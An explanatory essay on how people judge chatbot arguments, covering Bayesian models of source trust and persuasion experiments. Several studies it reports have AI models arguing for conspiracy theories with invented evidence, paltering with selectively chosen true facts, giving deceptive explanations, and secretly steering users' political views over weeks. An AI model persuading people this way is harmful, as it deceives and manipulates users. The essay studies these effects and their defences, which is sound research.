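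Most arguments need a little more trust than that. Barbara hinted that Steve had a girlfriend by mentioning his trips to New York. If Andy hadn't already noticed the trips, he had to take her word for them, though not for the girlfriend. In a second version of the story, Andy brings up the trips himself without seeing what they suggest, and Barbara only points out the connection, so he could be persuaded even if he thought she was a habitual liar.

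### What reasoning is for

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think humans evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade people who won't simply take their word. According to their argumentative theory, speakers use reasoning to find arguments that will convince others, and listeners use it to judge those arguments, so that they are convinced only when they should be. Psychologists have usually treated reasoning as a tool for thinking better on one's own, but Sperber and colleagues point out that it isn't very good at this, since people get simple logic problems wrong and often fail to correct plainly mistaken intuitions.

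The theory helps explain confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks. This habit is a serious fault in someone thinking alone but useful to an advocate. The theory predicts that people will be biased when they produce arguments and much more careful when they judge someone else's. *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Santibáñez Yáñez, 2012) reviews some of the evidence, including results from the Wason selection task, a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people normally fail it, but a majority of those who disagree with the rule pick the cards that could prove it false.

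When people disagree, each side can therefore look for its own arguments and leave the other side to find the flaws. When everyone agrees, nobody looks for flaws, and the group's views can become more extreme. If this carries over to chatbots, people should judge a chatbot's arguments best when it contradicts them, as it did in the conspiracy experiments, and worst when it agrees with them.

Santibáñez Yáñez doubts that the theory can explain why arguing should lead people to the truth. Mercier and Sperber say that speakers offer the first passable argument that comes to mind and improve it only if someone objects. If audiences often accept passable arguments, it is unclear how the process would favour good ones. Mercier and Sperber answer that such critics pay too much attention to speakers and forget that listeners evaluate what they hear.

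That answer works only if listeners evaluate arguments well. Mercier and Sperber also hold that every judgement about whether a conclusion follows ultimately rests on intuition, which is probably more reliable for everyday questions about a girlfriend in New York than for technical ones about the melting point of steel. People have also practised mostly on human opponents, who tend to offer lazy arguments, whereas a chatbot can produce a polished argument for either side in seconds. The theory therefore gives a good account of how an argument can persuade a distrustful listener, but a much weaker one of whether the listener is right to accept it.

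### How much should a distrustful listener move?

A model from the philosophy of science helps make this precise. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann asked how much a scientist should learn from an instrument that may not work. Researchers have since applied the model to human speakers, and it fits chatbots equally well.

Suppose a chatbot tells you that a restaurant has closed for good. Let *h* be the probability you gave this beforehand and *r* the probability that the chatbot is reliable. A reliable speaker, in this model, asserts the claim only if it is true. An unreliable one asserts it with probability *a* whether it is true or not. Your belief after hearing the claim should be

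*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) ÷ [*h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a*]

The top line is the chance that the restaurant has closed and the chatbot tells you so. The bottom line is the chance that the chatbot tells you it has closed, whether or not it has. Trust makes a very large difference to how much a bare assertion persuades you. With *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, your belief that the restaurant has closed rises to 0.39 if you think there is a 20% chance that the chatbot is reliable, and to 0.79 if you think there is an 80% chance.

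Suppose the chatbot instead points out that the restaurant's sign has gone, and you can see this from your window. Say 60% of closed restaurants have lost their sign, compared with 10% of open ones, so a missing sign is six times as likely if the restaurant has closed. Your odds were 0.3 to 0.7, and multiplying them by six raises your belief that it has closed to 0.72. The chatbot's reliability doesn't enter the calculation, because you aren't relying on it. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) explains that researchers who study argument in this way measure an argument's strength by how far it should rationally change a belief. Here, that strength comes entirely from the missing sign.

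(This assumes you learn nothing from the chatbot's choice of which fact to mention. If it noticed lights on in the kitchen and kept quiet about them, 0.72 is too high.)

Many of a chatbot's facts aren't visible from the window. If you have to take its word that the sign has gone, its reliability matters again. Bovens and Hartmann cover this case too. Let *p* be the probability of the fact if the claim is true and *q* its probability if the claim is false, here 0.6 and 0.1. Belief should then be

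*h*(*pr* + (1 − *r*)*a*) ÷ [*h*(*pr* + (1 − *r*)*a*) + (1 − *h*)(*qr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)]

| What the chatbot offers | Belief if *r* = 0.2 | Belief if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| A supporting fact you can't check | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| A supporting fact you can check | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The middle row shows, surprisingly, that an unchecked fact should persuade you less than the bare claim does. You have only the chatbot's word for the fact, and even if true, it is only a clue that the claim is true. Anyone persuaded more by a list of unchecked facts than by a plain assertion must be doing something the table leaves out.

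People may trust a chatbot more on facts than on conclusions. They may think it is good at looking things up but has poor judgement, or that it would slant a conclusion but not invent a missing sign. Someone who puts *r* at 0.2 for the conclusion and 0.8 for the fact should move to 0.39 after hearing the bare claim and 0.58 after hearing the fact. That person could still truthfully say in a survey that they don't trust AI.

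Old textbooks on argument classed attacks on a speaker's credibility as a fallacy, on the principle that only the argument counts. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), argue instead that an argument's strength depends on its content and source together. The table shows when each view is right. It is a mistake to dismiss a point about the sign because a chatbot made it if you can see the sign, but sensible if you can't.

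### Arguments can also earn trust

So far *r* has stayed fixed, but what a speaker says is also evidence about how reliable the speaker is. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people reason in both directions. Participants read claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and imagined hearing them from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. They gave more weight to a claim when they thought its source was reliable. They also judged a source less reliable when it made a surprising claim and more reliable when it made one they expected.

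In the Bovens and Hartmann model, hearing a chatbot say things you already know to be true can greatly increase your trust in it. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the chatbot is reliable. In this example, a reliable chatbot always gets such statements right and an unreliable one gets them right half the time, so each true statement doubles the odds that the chatbot is reliable. After four, the chance has risen to 80%. A distrustful listener who then hears an unfamiliar claim has some reason to believe it. Trust ought to grow this way, but a speaker who wants to mislead can also begin with familiar truths.

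Unfamiliar facts can have the opposite effect. Bovens and Hartmann show that a second favourable report from the same doubtful instrument should sometimes lower belief. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and an unreliable chatbot would produce a favourable fact 90% of the time, true or not. With the restaurant numbers, and if the facts are independent clues, the first unchecked fact raises belief from 0.300 to 0.327. The second lowers it to 0.322, and by the fifth it is down to 0.307. Belief falls because a run of only favourable facts is what one would expect from a chatbot that produces them whether or not they are true.

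The model fits a chatbot that answers a fixed list of questions better than one that chooses its own points, because even an honest advocate mentions mostly favourable facts. But it still gives a useful standard, which is that a listener who distrusts the speaker and can't check anything shouldn't find ten facts much more convincing than two.

### Taking the conspiracy conversations apart

People who talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory get facts, but also patient attention, long replies and a confident verdict. Any of these might change their minds. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues separated their effects by removing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 participants in total.

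In the first experiment, 1,290 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They then had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The two versions that told people about the AI's aim or presented the exchange as a debate worked about as well as the standard one. The table gives the other six.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
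|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI used about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Abstract statement | The belief people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | People rated the belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

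Only the last version clearly weakened the effect, by an estimated 7 points or so, with a plausible range of 3 to 11. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it after this version, compared with 16.5% after a standard conversation.

A chatbot that explains why the flag waved in a moon landing photograph has rebutted one premise, but a believer might accept the explanation and keep the theory. If people had been doing only that, belief should have fallen less when they rated an abstract statement that didn't mention the flag. It fell slightly more, although the difference could be due to chance.

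The version without facts comes close to testing Grice's distinction. The AI still told participants that their theory was false, so they could have taken its word for it. It was as friendly as in the standard conversation, according to automated ratings of its first messages. But it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead of reasons. It asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks, in 91% of its first messages. On average, it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

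Some of the remaining 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion. If ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as they did in the second experiment's control group, the AI's word, warmth and stories together accounted for only two or three points.

This version removed several things at once, including facts, sources, precise detail and logical reasoning, so it can't show which of them matters most. It may also have made the AI seem odd. Someone who asks how a steel tower could collapse and hears about grieving families might decide that the AI is dodging the question, and trust it less. In that case the experiment would slightly understate how persuasive a chatbot's word is on its own.

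The other changes made no detectable difference, but this is weaker evidence because the comparisons could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. Debate, neutrality or warmth might each add two or three points, which would be too little for the experiment to detect.

### Is the conversation necessary?

The second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, tested whether persuasion requires a conversation. Some participants received a single message responding to their theory and reasons, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation. Allowing for the change in the control group, Costello and colleagues estimate that one message produced 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

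More people dropped out of the conversation (5.1%) than out of the single message (0.8%). If everyone who left had stayed and not changed their minds, the single message would have kept about 82% of the effect, so dropouts don't explain the result.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* seems to show that conversation matters more. In that British research, talking to GPT-4o about politics was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The messages therefore had 71% and 66% of the effect of a conversation, which isn't very different from the 79% in the conspiracy experiment. The small gap may exist because the message in that experiment answered each person's own reasons.

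This counts against the idea that a chatbot persuades people mainly by wearing them down or by being pleasant to talk to. Conversation can still be useful, because someone with an unusual objection can raise it and get an answer. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange.

### Which facts did people take on trust?

Costello and colleagues also used AI models to extract and sort the chatbot's claims. In the first experiment, 47% of the distinct claims were specific and empirical, such as the claim that, according to a US government institute, the steel in the World Trade Center reached 1,000°C. Only 4% were logical inferences, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. The figures for GPT-5.2 in the second experiment were 37% and 16%. Most of the remaining claims were too general to check or didn't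 bear on whether the theory was true.

A reader can judge the point about secrecy without trusting the chatbot, as Andy could judge Barbara's. But few people know from memory how hot the steel was. Counting claims doesn't show which ones changed anyone's mind, and one good inference may persuade more than ten temperature figures. Still, if the mix of claims is any guide, much of the persuasion depended on premises that people accepted because the AI supplied them.

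These results show that a person's general attitude to AI is a poor guide to whether they will accept a particular fact from it, but not that trust is irrelevant. This would explain why distrust of AI weakened the chatbot's effect without removing it.

Citing others may also have helped. The researchers rated the AI's first messages for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five families. Belief fell by an extra 4.9 points when the use of facts and evidence was one standard deviation higher, and by an extra 3.2 points for the same increase in citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. A person who distrusts chatbots might trust a named laboratory or an engineering report if they believe the chatbot has quoted it correctly. These results are correlations, however, and good evidence may be easier to cite against weak theories, which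 people would give up more readily anyway.

Participants' own explanations are consistent with this. Those whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief hadn't fallen complained of thin evidence, but also called the AI biased or untrustworthy. People aren't always right about why they changed their minds, and they may prefer to credit good facts because that is more flattering than saying the AI sounded clever. Still, distrust seems to have given some people a reason to reject the argument, though others rarely cited trust as their reason for accepting it.

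The topic probably mattered too. Collins and colleagues describe a classic persuasion experiment in which participants were swayed by the reliability of the source when a topic had little to do with them, and by the strength of the arguments when it affected them personally. People in the conspiracy experiments were discussing a theory they had chosen and explained themselves. If they had cared less about the topic, they might have paid more attention to who was speaking.

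A person's willingness to follow evidence also seems to help. In an earlier conspiracy experiment by the same researchers, the chatbot's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in how open people said they were to revising their beliefs. People rated their openness about 12 days after the conversation, so being persuaded may have made some of them feel more open-minded. But even people one standard deviation below average in openness moved by about 12 points.

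### Do more facts persuade more people?

Politics might be different, because people's views on policy depend on values as well as facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them using a strategy the researchers chose at random.

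Giving facts and evidence was the most successful strategy, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's own moral values did worse than this basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, which involves asking people about their experiences and listening sympathetically. Tailoring arguments to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point.

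Costello and colleagues cite a similar finding from Hause Lin and colleagues, who tested AI canvassers during the 2025 election campaigns in Canada and Poland. Preventing the AI from making factual claims greatly reduced its influence. Facts therefore matter to persuasion beyond conspiracy theories.

The British researchers also counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, with a correlation of 0.76. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims could account for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had already trained for conversation.

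These figures don't establish that the number of facts itself persuades people. The correlation is based on only eight strategies, and its plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99. A model told to use evidence may also choose better points or organise them more clearly.

Another result in the same research suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. For some conversations, the researchers had a second model choose from at least 12 possible replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open models that had only basic conversational training, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would explain less than half a point. The rest must have come from which claims the model made or how it made them.

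The conspiracy experiments give another reason to doubt that each claim is worth 0.3 points. The AI made 17.7 claims per conversation in the concise version, compared with 26.2 in the standard version, so belief should have fallen by about 2.6 points less. Instead, it fell by an estimated 2.7 points more, and a shortfall as large as 2.6 points lies outside the plausible range. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted claims differently in the two projects. But it makes sense that the effect of extra claims would depend on the subject. Someone who believes in a conspiracy theory often has two or three reasons, and once the AI has answered those, further facts add little. A view on housing policy depends on many considerations, and each new one can shift it slightly.

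A large number of facts could also persuade people without their evaluating the argument. Readers may take a dense, detailed reply as a sign that the speaker knows the subject, in which case they are still judging the source. The British experiments can't separate this from real evaluation of the argument. A further experiment could add accurate facts that have no bearing on the conclusion. If those persuaded people too, it would mean that readers were treating the number of facts as a sign of expertise.

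### When the facts are wrong

If people checked an argument's premises, inaccurate premises should persuade them less. An AI model with web search rated 81% of the claims in the British conversations as accurate, but the most persuasive versions were less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

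False claims don't seem to have been what made these versions persuasive. When the researchers instructed one model to invent information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies probably arose because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of reliable ones. Whatever the cause, the instruction that made GPT-4o most persuasive also made its claims less trustworthy.

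In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) draws hope from this research because chatbots persuade the way people do, with evidence and argument rather than a secret psychological technique. People have been able to print books full of lies for centuries without losing the ability to argue about what is true. Stafford adds that participants give the models the benefit of the doubt, and expects models that spread falsehoods to lose it, along with their influence.

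The first half of this is well supported. The second half depends on people finding out that the facts were wrong. The students Jones and colleagues tested didn't learn to distrust a bad adviser without feedback, and someone who hears 25 facts about rent control, seven or eight of them wrong, will seldom find out which.

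## Does weighing the arguments protect people from false or one-sided ones?

Weighing arguments protects people only if bad arguments persuade them less than good ones. The conspiracy experiments described so far don't test this, because the chatbot nearly always had the better case.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (rated between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale). The researchers then randomly instructed the chatbot to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. In three of the experiments, they allowed it to invent evidence.

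### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. One participant initially rated their belief at 49 for the theory that the government controls people's behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft. The chatbot cited "classified documents" and laboratory tests that had supposedly found barium and aluminium in the air. The participant's rating rose to 99, and they called on everyone to "stand up to people in power".

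OpenAI's own safeguards made little difference. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9.

The truth did have one advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. One possible reason is that a false theory can sometimes be decisively refuted but never decisively proved.

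The fourth experiment used four leading models of early 2026, again with permission to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change when told to debunk it | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 4% |

Grok's case for the conspiracy theories was about four-fifths false, yet it changed people's beliefs as much as its case against them did. GPT-5.2 was also told to argue for the theories, but it mostly argued against them. People who talked to it ended up with more accurate beliefs because of how the model behaved, not because they judged arguments better.

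These results rely on conspiracy theories as a stand-in for falsehoods, but some participants chose theories that serious people still dispute, such as a laboratory origin for COVID-19. The participants were also undecided and had little knowledge or conviction to set against what they heard, so committed sceptics might have resisted more.

People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory didn't think less of the chatbot. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, slightly more than among people who heard the case against. They also rated the arguments as stronger. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments gives the debunking chatbot the better ratings, so it is unclear which one people preferred.)

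In the same experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who distrusted AI were less swayed by a misleading chatbot but also learned less from an accurate one. For each standard deviation less trust, the gap between the effects of promoting and debunking was smaller by 5.4 points, or about a fifth. This, too, is only a correlation, but it suggests that distrust weakens a chatbot's influence whether or not the chatbot is accurate.

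### Corrections, accuracy and what people share

After the chatbot promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, to about 3 points below its starting level.

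The harm was therefore reversible, at least within a few minutes. But the correction both told people about the source and gave them new arguments, so it is unclear which of these worked. The result also doesn't show that people had become better judges, since they believed one chatbot and then believed the next one that contradicted it.

The third experiment changed the chatbot's instructions instead, requiring it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did promote the theory, it raised belief 64% as much as the standard version had. These figures imply an average rise of only about 4 points across both groups of conversations. The instruction didn't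 weaken debunking, so it favoured the truth in a way that the participants' own judgement had not.

People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion by Claude or Grok, it rose by only about 9 points, even though promotion had changed private belief about as much as debunking had. Costello and colleagues suggest that people worry that sharing something false would hurt their reputation. They may equally worry about looking like conspiracy theorists, in which case they would also hesitate to share an unpopular theory that was true.

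### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Testing people with a quiz avoids disputes about which conspiracy theories are false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Americans and others recruited online answered ten two-option questions, with a reward for correct answers.

Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and for a wrong answer on the rest. Human persuaders earned more when they succeeded. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and "may or may not be helpful".

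| Who the participant talked to | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

A partner who was honest half the time didn't help people score higher than they did alone. Averaging the two columns gives 70.2% with a human partner, the same as taking the quiz alone, and 68.8% with Claude. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, people scored 75.3% alone and an average of 70.7% with the chatbot. If people could reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, such a partner would have raised their scores, because they could have kept the good arguments and ignored the rest.

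Still, misleading arguments didn't work as well as honest ones. People taking the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, and Claude's honest arguments corrected roughly two-fifths of those. Its misleading arguments overturned only about a fifth of the 70% that people would have got right. But this difference may have little to do with the arguments themselves. Wrong answers are often guesses, so people may give them up more easily than right answers, which they can often explain. Jones and colleagues likewise found that true answers were more persuasive mainly among people who had been confident beforehand.

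People also grew more resistant to Claude's misleading arguments, whose success rate fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or some 14 points over the whole quiz. Its honest arguments showed no reliable decline. Liu and colleagues found that participants who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% without that experience. These people may have known more, but the same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Being sure of one answer seems to have let people catch the chatbot misleading them, which made them less willing to follow it later.

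### What people notice about bad reasons

An argument can fail because its premises are false or because they don't support the conclusion. People seem to be somewhat better at noticing when the conclusion doesn't follow. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated headlines or trivia statements, read an AI's verdict, and rated them again. Some verdicts came with an explanation from GPT-3, a much older model.

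Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones, and more than a false verdict with no explanation. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking didn't necessarily protect people, and neither did distrusting the AI. But participants believed deceptive explanations less when they didn't logically support the verdict. For example, one explanation for the headline that the television network Newsmax plans to expand because of support for Donald Trump was that Newsmax has been a vocal Trump supporter and hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true even if Newsmax had no plan to expand.

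One example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. If other items contain similar mistakes, some of the "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were right.

People also judge reasons by whether they share the values behind them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children, along with answers from three AI advisers. When choosing which adviser to ask, participants most often picked the one that appealed to the values they ranked higher but recommended against the decision they favoured (40% of choices). They less often picked an adviser that appealed to the same values and recommended the decision they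 favoured. Someone devoted to family, for example, might prefer an adviser that says to take the promotion because the money will help the children. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so this preference isn't an error, but it suggests that a chatbot could make an unwelcome conclusion more acceptable by justifying it with a value the person holds.

### How true facts can mislead

Someone who spotted every false premise and bad inference could still be misled. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, most of what GPT-4o said when promoting conspiracy theories was accurate. Even in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second, and 5.1 in the third, where the chatbot had instructions to be truthful. The researchers call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

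In the restaurant example, seeing that the sign had gone raised your belief that the restaurant had closed from 0.30 to 0.72, because a missing sign is six times as likely if the restaurant has closed (60% against 10%). But that calculation assumed that the chatbot's choice of which fact to mention gave you no further evidence.

Now suppose the chatbot has instructions to convince you that the restaurant has closed. It checks 20 possible clues, such as the sign, the phone and the menu in the window. To keep the arithmetic simple, each clue is independent of the others and has the same probabilities as the missing sign. If any of them points to closure, the chatbot mentions one and keeps quiet about the rest. The chance that it has something to mention is

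1 − 0.4²⁰ ≈ 1.00 if the restaurant has closed

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88 if it is still open

The chatbot will almost always find a clue that the restaurant has closed, whether or not it has. Hearing one is therefore only 1.00 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.14 times as likely if the restaurant has closed as if it hasn't, and your belief should rise from 0.30 to just 0.33. The only change is in how the chatbot chose what to tell you, since the sign is still missing and a missing sign is still evidence of closure.

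More facts help, but how much they help depends on how many the chatbot had to choose from. The table assumes that the chatbot shows a fixed number of favourable facts whenever it can find that many.

| Favourable facts shown | Belief if the facts are taken at face value | Belief if chosen from 20 | Belief if chosen from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
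| 5 | Over 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.31 |

If the restaurant is open, five good clues that it's closed are hard to find among 20, so they should be quite convincing. Finding five among 100 is easy even if it's open, so they should convince almost nobody. A person arguing from memory may know a handful of relevant facts, but a chatbot can draw on a huge number, and the more facts it can choose from, the less its favourable ones prove.

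Selection matters much less when a true fact is very strong evidence. If the chatbot shows you a genuine video of the restaurant being demolished this morning, it doesn't matter how many other clues it searched through, because that video couldn't exist if the restaurant were open. Selection does the most harm when evidence is only suggestive, as is much of the evidence about housing policy and most of the evidence for conspiracy theories.

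The argument alone isn't enough to work out the right belief in this example. You also need to know about its source, specifically the chatbot's goal and how many facts it could choose from. The premises can settle what to believe, as Grice hoped they would, only if the listener knows how the speaker picked them.

### Do people allow for what they haven't seen?

Lawyers openly choose evidence that favors their side, so legal cases are a good way to test whether people allow for what has been left out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of legal cases. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students read only the plaintiff's arguments, some only the defendant's, and some both. They then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would support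 the plaintiff.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could. They repeatedly told the students that the jurors had seen more than the students had. The lawyers' arguments added no facts to the background that everyone read, and the missing arguments were easy to guess. Still, students who saw only the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who saw only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the averages were 12.6 and 7.7.

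Students who had seen one side were also slightly more confident than those who had seen both, though generally less accurate. The arguments for one side form a consistent story, and people seem to mistake consistency for good evidence. Checking for coherence has the same problem, since facts chosen to support one side will fit together.

Brenner and colleagues didn't test students who were unaware that their information was one-sided, so their experiment can't show how much knowing this helped. It may have helped a good deal, as intent warnings do, without removing the bias.

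In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested the same weakness with a guessing task. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more money the closer they came to guessing the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them more of the six, favouring those that agreed with their guess. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

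In one round, a participant who guessed "above 100" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70, bringing the overall average down to 110. The median answer was 110 in a control group that saw the hidden numbers as 70s, and 120 in the group that had to work them out.

That middling figure combines two groups of people. Many participants corrected properly for the hidden numbers, and many others just averaged the ones they could see. Feedback on six earlier rounds didn't reduce the neglect. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, more people ignored the hidden ones, although the hidden ones were no harder to infer. This suggests that people who are busy with the evidence in front of them don't think to ask what is missing, and a chatbot that produces 25 facts in a few minutes gives its readers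 a lot to process.

In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' results.

It is less clear how much harm selective evidence does in everyday chatbot use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot platform for 12 weeks. For the last eight, some used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for other participants who had one openly persuasive conversation.

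The chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening and avoid arousing suspicion, so it probably couldn't argue as hard as in a conversation devoted to the subject. The result therefore doesn't show that people saw through the hidden persuasion. But it is a reason not to assume that effects from ten-minute experiments simply add up over months of ordinary use.

### Asking about the other side

Asking the students one question before they predicted the jury's vote did a lot to correct their predictions. Brenner and colleagues asked some of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so they evidently had a reasonable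 view of the other side but didn't use it until they were asked.

Enke had similar success with an on-screen reminder to pay attention to the numbers participants couldn't see, which cut neglect by about half. Either prompt would be easy to add to a chatbot. However, these participants were predicting votes or averages rather than deciding what they believed. A prompt about the missing side could also make people doubt an honest adviser who had already given a balanced account.

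A second chatbot can present the other side, so that people don't have to imagine it themselves. AI safety researchers call this debate, and they study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. People chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

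Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though people could question the adviser. It argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. As in the quiz, people couldn't tell from one side's arguments which side was right.

The gain from debate is encouraging, but accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the human experiments averaged only about a hundred participants each. Some of the improvement may also have come from people who were wrong becoming unsure. When Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily be chance.

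Other research on debate is somewhat more favourable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right about 70% of the time after a debate, and both human and AI judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. In the earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise judges didn't consistently do better with debate than alone.

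The restaurant example suggests why hearing both sides might not be enough. If each side offers one true fact, your belief should still be about 0.33, because an advocate for either side can almost always find one. A debate becomes informative when each side can show how much evidence it has, or explain why the other's best fact is weak.

### Asking people to think harder

Another approach is to make people examine their own reasons. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested this on people who leaned towards a conspiracy theory but weren't certain of it. Some wrote down their reasons for believing it, some wrote down their doubts, and some talked to a chatbot that asked about both without offering any facts. Belief fell in all three groups.

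But it fell about as much when people reflected on their doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Reflection therefore seems to have lowered people's belief in whatever they were thinking about. It had no detectable effect on those most prone to conspiracy thinking, or on people who said it was extremely important to them that the belief was accurate. The researchers suspect that this second group were really reporting how sure they were of being right.

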